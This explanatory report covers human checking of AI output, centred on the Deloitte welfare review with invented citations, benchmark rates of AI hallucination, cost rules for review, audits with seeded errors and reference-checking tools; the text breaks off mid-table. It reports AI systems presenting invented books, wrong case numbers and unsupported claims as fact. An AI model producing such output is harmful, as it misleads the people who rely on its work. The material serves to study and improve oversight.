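# Human verification of high-stakes AI output: citations, identifiers and security advisories

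## What is being checked, and why AI errors are hard to see

Human verification of AI output means that a person compares what an AI system has written with an independent record before anyone relies on it. It matters most for material that people act on without checking the source, such as legal and scholarly references, names of software packages, codes and reports of security flaws. AI systems sometimes present such material as fact when it is false or refers to something that does not exist, which researchers call hallucination. Many of the errors are in identifiers, which are strings meant to refer to exactly one thing, such as a court's case number, a package name or a DOI (the permanent code that a publisher registers for an article). Each identifier has an authoritative record, the register or original document that determines whether it is correct, such as the court's own docket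 for a case number.

### The Deloitte report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The trade publication CFO Dive puts the contract at about A$440,000. The department published the 237-page final report, dated 4 July 2025, on its website that month.

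Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that Deloitte's report cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of constitutional law at the same university. According to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025; the price is in US dollars), he knew at once that something was wrong because he had never heard of the book and its title lay outside her field. On 22 August a journalist took the matter to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. Emails that the department later released under freedom of information law list two books that Crawford never wrote and a journal article by Carolyn Adams that does not appear to exist (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). On 27 August the journalist also raised a court case, *Amato v Commonwealth*. The report quoted the judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of the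 orders, which contain no such paragraphs.

Deloitte's staff made the errors late in the job, using AI tools. In a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), the firm said its team had used the tools for two publishing tasks: to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case and to "complete and format citations". For the citations, staff pasted in the full source list and the draft citations. The firm said a review of the output had corrected some errors and missed others. Six weeks later, in a letter of apology from its chief executive published by Australia's parliament, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and they leave unclear whether a proper review missed invented books or no proper review took place.

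The department missed them as well. A second release by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) shows that an official emailed Deloitte twelve problems with the footnotes and page layout on 1 July, three days before the final version. Nine were about broken web links and three were about page numbers. The invented books and article had no web addresses, so checking links could not have caught them.

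Deloitte refunded the last instalment of A$97,587.11, roughly 22% of the contract, after the department demanded it. The public bore the rest of the cost, and officials spent time going through the footnotes one by one. Deloitte maintained throughout that its findings and recommendations stood. In December 2025 the government was still reviewing the firm's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

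### How a model produces a reference

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word or a syllable. From all the text so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likelier tokens and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. For a reference made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the probability of the whole string is a product:

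P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A language model calculates the probability of a reference by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, and none of those probabilities measures whether the cited book exists. Training makes strings that resemble the training text more probable. If thousands of documents cite a work in the same words, the most likely string is also the correct reference. If only a few cite it, the model has learned the general form of such references far better than the details of that one.

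One of the non-existent books that the Deloitte report attributed to Crawford was *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion* (Federation Press, 2021). Crawford did write *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution* for Federation Press, and she co-wrote a chapter in the publisher's 2021 volume on automated government. The false citation therefore combines an author, opening words, a publisher and a year that all appear in real publications. Nobody has published a log of the model's output, so this account of the error is a reconstruction, but it fits how models generate text. After "The Rule of Law and", several continuations are likely, and nothing makes the model choose the published one.

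Format is the easiest part of a reference to learn, because every reference of a given type repeats it. In three places the report gave *Amato* the Federal Court number FCA 1019 of 2021, which is well formed but belongs to an unrelated migration case. Where a court numbers its judgments in sequence, a made-up number within the usual range will often match a real case. Names can mislead in the same way. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 146,932 invented references entered four large collections of papers in 2025, and finds that those bearing a real researcher's name lean towards prominent researchers.

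A model can also decline to answer, but not in a pattern that helps checkers. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked several models short questions about fictitious artworks and papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models declined more often on the fictitious items and made more things up about the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that an obscure work leaves some trace in the training text, which gives a guess a chance of being right, while a fictitious one leaves none. Errors are then more common on subjects that ordinary readers know little about, whereas Rudge caught the false book because he knew the field.

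When a model can search the web or a database, it writes a query, and software runs it and adds the results (titles, addresses, passages) to the text that the model continues. Copying a title from that text is much easier than reconstructing it from training, so the model invents works less often. But it still writes the sentence around the reference by prediction, and can attach a real source to a claim that came from somewhere else. Software that inserts references directly from a database record almost guarantees that the work exists, but the work may still not support the sentence.

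### Existence, match and support

Checking a reference can mean three things. In an invented example, an AI system writes that nurses on twelve-hour shifts make twice as many medication errors as nurses on eight-hour shifts, and cites "Okafor and Lind, 'Shift Length and Medication Errors', *Ward Practice*, 2019". An existence check means searching for the article, which is on the journal's website. A match check means comparing the citation with the journal's record. The authors and title agree, but the year should be 2018. A support check means reading the article to see whether it backs the claim. The article reports no difference between the shifts. A checker who stopped after the search would have approved a claim about patient safety that its source contradicts.

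The Deloitte report failed at each level. Adams's article fails the existence check. The case number passes that check but fails the match check, because it belongs to someone else's case. The third kind of failure is harder to establish. The report cited a 2024 article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney, under a wrong title, to support a modular design for the computer system. According to the journalist's enquiry, Carney argues in the article against excessive and restrictive conditions on welfare. In a draft reply, Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic", arguing that Carney objects to rigid systems and that a modular one would be more flexible. A library catalogue can confirm that an article exists and what its title is, but settling this dispute takes someone who has read the article and understands the argument.

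Officials at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later went through the footnotes using a table with columns for a finding, notes, a link and a "Deloitte reference", but no column for whether the source supported the claim. One entry treats Crawford's *Administrative Discretion* as a real book with the wrong title, a natural explanation for a reference that looks almost right. For Adams's missing article on choice and responsibility in social security, the table lists an apparent replacement from Deloitte, an article by Adams about the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office. That article exists, but it is hard to see how it could support the same sentence.

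### How often models with search still get it wrong

HalluHard, the benchmark behind the experiment on obscure works, measures how much search helps. Fan and colleagues assembled 950 questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, and had a second model ask two follow-up questions in each conversation. They told the models under test to cite sources for their factual claims. An AI judge then looked up a sample of the claims and read the cited sources in full, including PDFs. A claim counted as hallucinated if the reference was wrong or the source did not support the claim. A coding answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a package, import or function that does not exist.

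With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 30.2% of cases and GPT-5.2-thinking in 38.2%. Without it the rates were 60.0% and 53.8%. On the research questions, the researchers also measured failures of the reference and failures of the content separately:

| Model | Reference wrong | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
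| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search removed most of the errors that a catalogue lookup would find, but left many that can be found only by reading the cited source. These rates do not carry over to everyday questions, because Fan and colleagues deliberately chose hard ones. The judge is also imperfect: it agreed with human annotators on 97% of references but on only 87.9% of content decisions, where two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. This disagreement is too small to explain the gaps of 22 and 45 percentage points between the two columns.

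Both models date from late 2025. More capable models generally did better on HalluHard, but a later test gives reason to doubt that the problem will shrink by itself. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC had 14 models write cited reports from the web. Every link that GPT-5.4 supplied worked, yet the cited pages supported only 47.7% of its claims. The figure was 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 but only 54.2% for its successor, Opus 4.6. The AI judge marked uncertain cases as unsupported, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. Allowing more searching, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, reduced the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6, although the links still worked.

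Part of the explanation may be how many times a fact is passed on. Research systems often divide the work among several agents, copies of a model with separate tasks, which pass notes to one another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source systems of this kind. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of passages copied from a single page contained mistakes. When the system summarised all the pages from a query together, 62.0% of the sampled sentences had a factual or citation mistake.

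Machines help most with checking whether a cited source exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses cited by ten older models with search were dead and had no record in the Internet Archive, so they had probably never existed. When the researchers gave three newer models a link checker, dead links fell below 1%. The work left for a person is mostly reading, which is slow.

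### Describing a reviewer's performance

An arrangement has a human in the loop if a person must approve or can correct an AI output before it takes effect, as when a lawyer signs off an AI-drafted brief before filing it. That person can trust the output too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, an editor might search a catalogue for a cited book, find nothing, and keep the reference because it looks complete. Under-reliance is the opposite error, rejecting correct output. The same editor might strike out a sound reference because a chatbot supplied it.

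Four numbers describe how well a human or machine checker performs. Suppose a document has 200 references, 10 of them wrong. A reviewer flags 8 of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 19 of the 190 correct ones.

- Prevalence is the share of all items that are wrong: 10 of 200, or 5%.
- The detection rate is the share of wrong items that the reviewer flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer flags: 19 of 190, or 10%.
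- Precision is the share of flagged items that are really wrong: 8 of 27, or about 30%.

This reviewer judges nine in ten references correctly, yet seven in ten of its flags are false alarms. Following up the flags reveals the precision but not the two wrong references that the reviewer missed, so an organisation can work with a reviewer for years without learning the detection rate.

### When a person can check

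Whoever prompted the AI system is responsible for checking its output before it goes into a document or a decision. At Deloitte, this was the easiest point to check, because the staff had just pasted the complete source list into the tool and any work in the output that was not on that list was suspect.

Before publication, a reviewer checks the finished document, as Deloitte's internal review should have done. By then AI text and human text look alike, and the reviewer may not have the source list.

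Checking material on receipt falls to the client, judge, software maintainer or reader, who usually knows least about how it was produced. For example, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had agreed to the use of AI tools to analyse computer code. It later complained that Deloitte had apologised for the faulty citations without attributing them to AI.

Disclosing the use of AI does not by itself prevent these errors. In October 2026 Western Australia sought a refund from Deloitte for a A$166,000 study on merging three universities (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). This time the firm had stated in the report that it used AI to gather research, summarise and proofread. Critics still found invented references after publication, beginning with a post on Reddit. Guardian Australia then found two costs in the appendix that add up to A$659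 million, although the printed total was A$399 million. Finding a mistake like that requires redoing the sum, because there is no register to check it against.

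## Deciding how much to check

Opening every cited source and redoing every sum in a long report can take longer than writing it. Anyone who uses AI output regularly has to choose which items a person checks in full, which a person spot-checks and which only a machine looks up. The choice depends on how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo it, how common errors are and how much work a check takes.

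### The cost rule

Take a single item, such as a reference, and let p be the prevalence, here the chance that the item is wrong. If nobody reviews it, the expected loss is p·L, where L is the loss from an error that gets through. If a person reviews it, the expected cost has three parts:

- The check costs c, whether or not the item is wrong.
- The reviewer misses some errors. With a detection rate of d, the expected loss from these is p·(1 − d)·L.
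- The reviewer flags some correct items. With a false positive rate of f, and a cost of K to sort out each false alarm, this adds (1 − p)·f·K.

Review pays when the three parts together come to less than p·L. Rearranging gives the rule:

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·K

The left side is the loss that review prevents, and the right side is the resources that review uses. Someone still has to fix an error caught in review, so L should include only the extra loss from discovering it later. L is larger when an error is harder to reverse. A colleague who finds a dead link in an internal note loses a few minutes, but nobody can recall a payment already spent or a drug already given.

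Solving for p gives the break-even prevalence, above which review pays:

p* = (c + f·K) / (d·L + f·K)

Published versions of the rule are simpler. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses the standard cost-loss model, in which review catches every error and raises no false alarms, so review is worthwhile whenever p exceeds c/L. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, allows for errors that remain after review but not for false alarms. He concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field of a document, because a wrong amount and a wrong letter in a description have different consequences.

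The cost c should include the delay to other work while someone checks. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this as a queue and finds that the break-even point rises as reviewers' time gets scarcer. An overloaded team will therefore let more drafts through unchecked, even if it follows the rule exactly.

### Two worked examples

The figures below are invented, with all losses given in minutes of working time. In the first case, an AI system compiles a reading list for colleagues, who will notice a bad reference when they try to find it. In the second, it drafts a court filing, where an invented case could lead to a hearing, a corrected brief and a penalty, together equivalent to 3,000 minutes (50 hours) of work.

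| | Reading list | Court filing |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, p | 5% | 2% |
| Detection rate, d | 80% | 70% |
| Loss per error, L | 5 | 3,000 |
| Cost per check, c | 3 | 15 |
| False positive rate, f | 10% | 5% |
| Cost of a false alarm, K | 5 | 20 |
| Loss prevented per item | 0.2 | 42 |
| Cost of review per item | 3.5 | 16 |
| Break-even prevalence | 78% | 0.76% |

A human check of the reading list costs about seventeen times what it saves, and would be worthwhile only if more than three-quarters of the references were wrong. Checking the filing saves more than twice what it costs, even though the filing has fewer errors and a less effective reviewer.

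A machine lookup might still suit the reading list. Suppose it takes 0.01 minutes per reference, finds half of the wrong ones and wrongly flags 2% of the correct ones. It then prevents the loss of 0.125 minutes per reference but uses 0.105, nearly all of it spent by people following up false alarms. At a false positive rate of 3% it would use more time than it saves, so the precision of an automatic checker matters even when it takes almost no time to run.

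L is usually the hardest number to estimate, but the rule can be rearranged to find the loss above which review is worthwhile. For the filing, this is 16/(0.02 × 0.7), or about 1,140 minutes, so the lawyers need to decide only whether an invented case would lose them more than 19 hours. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) recommends the same approach for judging whether an AI tool saves time. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

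### Full check, sample or lookup

In practice the choice can follow these steps:

1. Divide the output by type of item and by use. A reference in a filing and the same reference in a reading list belong in different groups.
2. Run a machine lookup on every identifier, unless its false alarms cost more than the errors it finds.
3. For each group, estimate what the lookup leaves (the remaining prevalence) and calculate the break-even prevalence for a human check.
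4. If the remaining prevalence is above break-even, or nobody has measured it, have a person check every item.
5. If an audit puts it below break-even with reasonable confidence, have a person check a random sample and return to full checking if the sample gets worse.

If all the items in a group are equally likely to be wrong, then under the rule it is best to check all of them or none, never a sample. Checking a 10% sample can remove only about a tenth of the errors. The purpose of sampling is to detect a rise in the prevalence of errors, for example after a change of model or a new kind of request.

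Dividing the output matters because an average can hide a failing task. *The Checking Problem* (2026) reports that, in tests for regulated firms, one open-weight model scored 0.927 across all workflows but only 0.319 on reconciling accounts. A firm that relied on the overall score would have checked the reconciliations far too lightly.

People can check fewer items in a group if the doubtful ones are easy to spot. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much review a system needs.

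Expected cost is also the wrong test for some harms. If one wrong dose could kill a patient, savings on a thousand harmless items do not make up for it. Lonkar proposes setting a maximum error rate for each critical field before testing begins. A system qualifies for automatic processing only if the upper end of the uncertainty range for each critical field's error rate is below that field's maximum, however well the system does elsewhere. Otherwise, a person verifies the critical fields before anyone uses them.

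### How small error rates add up

A reader usually relies on a whole document, so a small error rate per item can be misleading. If each of a document's 40 references has a 1% chance of being wrong, the document has about a 33% chance of containing at least one bad reference (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). At 5% per reference, the chance is 87%. For 95% of such documents to be free of errors, no more than about one reference in 780 can be wrong.

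These figures assume that errors occur independently, which they often do not. If one careless prompt causes errors throughout a list, fewer documents contain errors but the affected ones contain several. The average is still 0.4 bad references per document at a 1% error rate.

Review reduces the number of errors but rarely removes them all. If 2% of 1,000 items are wrong, a reviewer who detects 70% of errors catches 14 of the 20 and misses six. In general, if a share p of the items is wrong and the reviewer detects a share d of the errors, a share p·(1 − d) of the items is still wrong after review, here 0.6%. At that rate, a document with 40 references has about a 21% chance of containing at least one bad reference, down from 55% before review.

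In the filing example, a second check of the same kind would cost more than it saved, because the 0.6% error prevalence remaining after the first check is below the break-even prevalence of 0.76%. It would save even less if the second reviewer tended to miss the same errors as the first. Cheaper checks or a higher detection rate would change this result.

The detection rate also depends on how long the reviewer looks. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. If κ is 5 minutes, a 5-minute check finds 63% of errors and a 15-minute check finds 95%. The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute on average. In Lijo's main example, an error loses 600 minutes if it gets through and 10 if review catches it, so checking is worthwhile only when more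 than 0.85% of outputs contain an error. Above that rate, the model implies that a well-informed reviewer lets through errors in about 0.85% of outputs however good the AI system is, because the reviewer spends less time checking a better system. Improving the system therefore makes the work faster but not more accurate until the system is good enough to leave unchecked. This result follows from the assumed search curve, and nobody has tested it on people.

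### Estimating prevalence with a random audit

A reviewer can estimate p by drawing items at random from real work and checking each one thoroughly against the authoritative record. Published error rates are a poor substitute because they depend on the questions asked. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of invented package names, found higher rates for every model tested with prompts written by a language model than with questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow.

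An audit can find no errors even when some exist. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 items would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none in 300 items therefore puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. More generally, finding none in n items puts the rate below about 3/n at the same confidence level. If the audit finds six errors in 300 items, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3%.

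In the filing example, 300 clean references would not be enough to stop checking, because they would only put the error rate below about 1%, and the break-even prevalence is 0.76%. Stopping would take about 390 clean references (3 divided by 0.0076). Lonkar warns that the calculation assumes independent items, and pages from one statement or invoices from one supplier are not independent. Sixty references from each of five reports provide much less evidence than one reference from each of 300 reports. If the auditor catches only 70% of errors, a clean audit of 300 references puts the error rate below about 1.4%, not 1%.

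Lijo tested what happens when reviewers are misinformed about how many drafts contain an error. The reviewers were copies of an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results are not direct evidence about people. Each reviewer checked a brief containing nine financial figures and could look up the true values. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as 10 hours, so checking every figure was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. The actual rate was 30%. Reviewers who were told this let no errors through. Of the 40 who were told the rate was 3%, 29 looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. This saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors. Not checking would have been the right choice if the rate had been 3%, so the loss came from the false rate and not from the reviewers'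 reasoning.

The same experiment includes a case where review was unnecessary. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote 140 briefs with no errors of its own. That puts its error rate below 2.1%, under the 4.5% break-even rate, although the briefs covered only 20 sets of company filings and so were not fully independent. An organisation unsure how common errors are should guess high. In Lijo's model, with κ at 5 minutes, an organisation that underestimates the error rate tenfold loses 33.5 minutes per task, while one that overestimates it tenfold loses 7.

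### Estimating detection with seeded errors

An audit of raw AI output measures how common errors are, but not what share of them reviewers catch. To measure that share, someone plants known errors among real items, keeps a list of them, counts how many the reviewers flag, and removes them all before the work goes out. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 250 planted errors.

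The seeded errors need to cover every kind of mistake that matters. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewers caught 89% of figures copied from the wrong company but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of error. Similarly, seeding fifty invented books does not test whether reviewers notice a real book that does not support the claim.

The test should also include correct items. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test must measure both whether reviewers catch AI errors and whether they leave correct output alone, since a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect detection rate. The method can also test automated checkers. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) seeded 553 faults in research claims. A conventional program that recomputed the results caught all of them, while two AI judges given the same evidence caught 61.8% and 57.7%. None of the three raised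 a false alarm on 19 correct items, but a sample that small is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 15%.

Artificial errors are often too easy to spot. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into research papers to test AI reviewers. Human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 contradictions did not fit the surrounding sentences. Real mistakes saved from earlier reviews make better test errors. Adding many errors at once can also inflate the measured detection rate, because people miss rare errors more often than common ones.

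### Threat images in airport screening

Airports have used this method the longest. A system called threat image projection adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener spots it and gives feedback. Under European Union rules, many airports retrain screeners who miss too many of these images, and the screeners must pass a test before returning to work.

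Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied an airport where screeners detected 88% of the projected threats. They asked 51 professional screeners to rate how realistic 600 of the images were. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic because the object was badly placed or because no attacker would hide it there (for example, a gun lying on top of a small purse). The share was 65% for objects projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. The researchers concluded that the 88% probably overstates how many real threats the screeners would catch. The detection rate is still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test.

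The score also measures only detection. A screener can raise it by stopping more bags, but each false alarm leads to a second search, typically by hand and with a test for traces of explosives, as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes.

Such a programme can fail in practice, as experience in the United States shows. A Government Accountability Office official told the Senate that nearly 14% of airports had reported no projection results for the 2013 financial year (Grover, 2016, *Aviation Security*). Some new X-ray machines had run for long periods with projection switched off because of software problems.

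The Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, also sent people through them with hidden weapons. When it hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports, screeners at most of them did worse than local staff had reported. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. An organisation that plants errors in AI output to test its reviewers faces the same risk if the reviewers' own manager chooses the errors and the date. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests a similar form of "mystery shopping" for AI decisions, which gives reviewers deliberately misleading information.

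### What an override rate can show

Many organisations judge review by the override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. It is easy to log, but it combines three unknowns:

override rate = p·d + (1 − p)·f

A low rate can mean that the AI system is accurate or that the reviewers are careless. In each of these invented cases, reviewers override 20 of 1,000 outputs:

| | Wrong outputs | Caught | Missed | Correct outputs overridden |
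|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI, careful reviewers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Inaccurate AI, careless reviewers | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Faultless AI, mistaken reviewers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The log shows a 2% correction rate every time. A high rate would be just as hard to interpret, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against treating frequent corrections as proof of good oversight. Individual agreements are ambiguous too. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first judgement matches the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it.

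*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing how often a reviewer overrides the machine with the machine's measured error rate, on the grounds that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. The comparison needs a large enough sample, because if 0.5% of outputs are wrong, even a perfect reviewer will find nothing to override in about 61% of batches of 100.

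A random audit of the outputs that reviewers accepted distinguishes the first two cases. Among 300 accepted outputs, a thorough auditor would find no errors in the first case and about 24 in the second. Auditing the 20 overrides as well identifies the third case, in which every override was a mistake. The two audits also give the detection rate for real errors without any seeding. In the second case, reviewers made 20 justified overrides and missed an estimated 80 errors, a detection rate of 20%.

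## Checking scholarly references

Publishers register most new articles, and several free databases list them, so anyone can look up a scholarly reference in a minute or two. Zhao and colleagues rank invented references among the easiest hallucinations to detect, but large numbers of them still get into print.

### How many reach print

The estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 covers three preprint servers, where authors post papers before peer review, and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The servers are arXiv, mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science; bioRxiv, for biology; and SSRN, for social science and law.

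Zhao and colleagues estimated how many references were invented, without deciding whether any single one was fake. They searched for the titles of 111 million references in two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and then in Google Scholar. Some real references fail such a search because software garbled the title or no index lists the work. The failure rate was steady until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the researchers took that rate as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. For example, if 1% of references failed before ChatGPT and 1.4% fail now, the estimate is four invented references per thousand. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. The total for the year assumes that the trend continued to December.

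Existing safeguards stopped few invented references. Moderators at arXiv do not systematically audit reference lists. The manuscripts they rejected contained more invented references than those they accepted, but an estimated 78.8% of invented references still got past them. The researchers also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to the versions that journals later published, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

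A second audit gives a much lower count. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 PubMed Central papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. One paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 60% of the 30 references that the team could check were invented, and each invented reference was credited to real urologists.

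Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, about twice what Topaz's team found there in 38 months. Much of the gap probably arises because Topaz's team started from identifiers. For each reference with a DOI or a PubMed number, software compared the citation with the record registered under that identifier. If the two disagreed, the team searched four databases for the title and counted the reference as fabricated only if none of them listed it. This check did not cover about 29 million of the 126 million references. An invented work has no identifier of its own, so these may include many invented references. Topaz's team estimated that 91% of its findings were correct but, as Practical Neurology notes, did not estimate how many cases it missed.

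Zhao and colleagues started from the title, so their method includes references without identifiers, but it also includes anything else that made titles harder to find after 2022. Topaz's figure is therefore best read as a minimum built from individual cases, and Zhao's as an estimate of the total with more room for error. Neither figure shows that a language model wrote any particular reference, and Topaz's team names paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, as another possible source.

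Manual searches within single fields find fewer invented references, but they also show an increase. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) confirmed 3 invented references at the main computing education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of the papers had at least one.

### Checking one reference

The steps below are ordered from quickest to slowest. A reference that fails an early step still needs the next check, because each kind of failure can have an innocent cause.

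1. **Resolve the DOI.** Enter it at the DOI system's own lookup page, which forwards to the publisher. If it leads nowhere, check for missing or extra characters before suspecting an invention. Some real papers also carry numbers that never resolve. The ACM, a large computing society, displays identifiers beginning with 10.5555 as DOIs although nobody has registered them, as İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, points out.
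2. **Compare the details with the registered record.** Read the title word by word, then check every author, the journal or conference, and the year. A working DOI proves only that something exists under that number.
3. **Search several databases.** Look for the exact title first, then for the authors and year. If nothing turns up, open the contents page of the journal issue or conference volume that the reference names.
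4. **Read the source.** Find the passage that is supposed to support the sentence, and check that it makes the same claim about the same subject.

The second step catches many errors that the first does not. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested 2,736 references that the model gave for orthopaedic guidelines. Only 7% were invented, but 37% had the wrong PubMed number and barely half were correct in every detail. Denny and colleagues give the example of a published paper that cites "Conversing with Copilot", a real article from 2023, with the year 2024 and three authors who did not write it.

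A wrong detail does not prove that AI was involved. Long before chatbots, researchers copied references from one another, mistakes included. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found the same wrong title for the paper *AugMix* in 16 conference papers. The "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, supplied that title and was the likely source. The database can also have the citing paper's references wrong. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match, and in 229 of them the printed paper was right and the publisher's copy of its reference list was wrong. A checker should therefore look at the citing paper's PDF before accusing anyone.

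In the third step, the contents page can show whether a paper was published in the cited venue when a search cannot. Xu and colleagues could not find "Heimdallr", a paper cited as part of a 2021 systems conference, in any database, so they went through the complete proceedings and confirmed that it was not there. A listing in Google Scholar may mean only that other papers cite the work, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such listings with no corresponding publication. A checker therefore needs to find the work itself, or at least a publisher's record of it.

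The checker should also record whether a search found nothing or never finished. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of AI advice on orthodontics, classes results as verified, non-retrievable or not assessed, the last for cases where the database did not respond. Denny and colleagues have a second person repeat the search for every reference the first could not find.

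Reading the source matters most when the reference came from an academic search tool. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references and found that such tools almost never invent works. The remaining problems are small errors in the reference details and real papers that do not support the claim they are cited for.

### Easy, medium and hard cases

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) sorts faulty references by how much effort it takes a person to expose them. Its benchmark has 2,526 references to machine-learning papers, of which 1,490 are faulty in one of 14 ways.

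| Difficulty | Example | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The DOI 10.9999/nips2024.1847, which leads nowhere | Resolving the DOI |
| Medium | A working DOI that belongs to a different paper | Comparing title and authors with the registered record |
| Hard | "Attention Is All You Want", for the real paper "Attention Is All You Need" | Comparing the title word by word with the database entry |

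The last row has an altered title but the correct DOI, authors and conference, so a program that only checks that DOIs resolve would accept it. Such a program caught 57% of the easy cases in the benchmark, 12% of the medium ones and 9% of the hard ones.

The hard group also includes realistic-looking references that are entirely invented, which checkers can detect only by searching several databases. These are the most common kind in practice, making up 40 of 72 faulty references that Kim and colleagues collected from earlier investigations of published papers.

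None of the 14 types involves a real, correctly cited paper that fails to support the claim. The results for automatic checkers below therefore cover only checks of whether a cited paper exists and whether the reference matches it.

### How automatic checkers perform

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked every reference by hand and found 33 bad and 71 good.

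| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed one bad reference but flagged half of the good ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the bad references. The test is small, and some tools were used outside the conditions they were built for. HalRef is designed for papers in the format of one family of conferences, and HalluCiteChecker searches only three databases, all strongest in computing and related subjects. Badalova and Mayr blame many of the errors on text extraction from PDFs, missing details and gaps in the databases.

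*HALLMARK* is larger and includes language models. The rates below are for 1,119 of its references, 606 of them faulty. "From memory" means the model judged each reference without looking anything up.

| Checker | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% |
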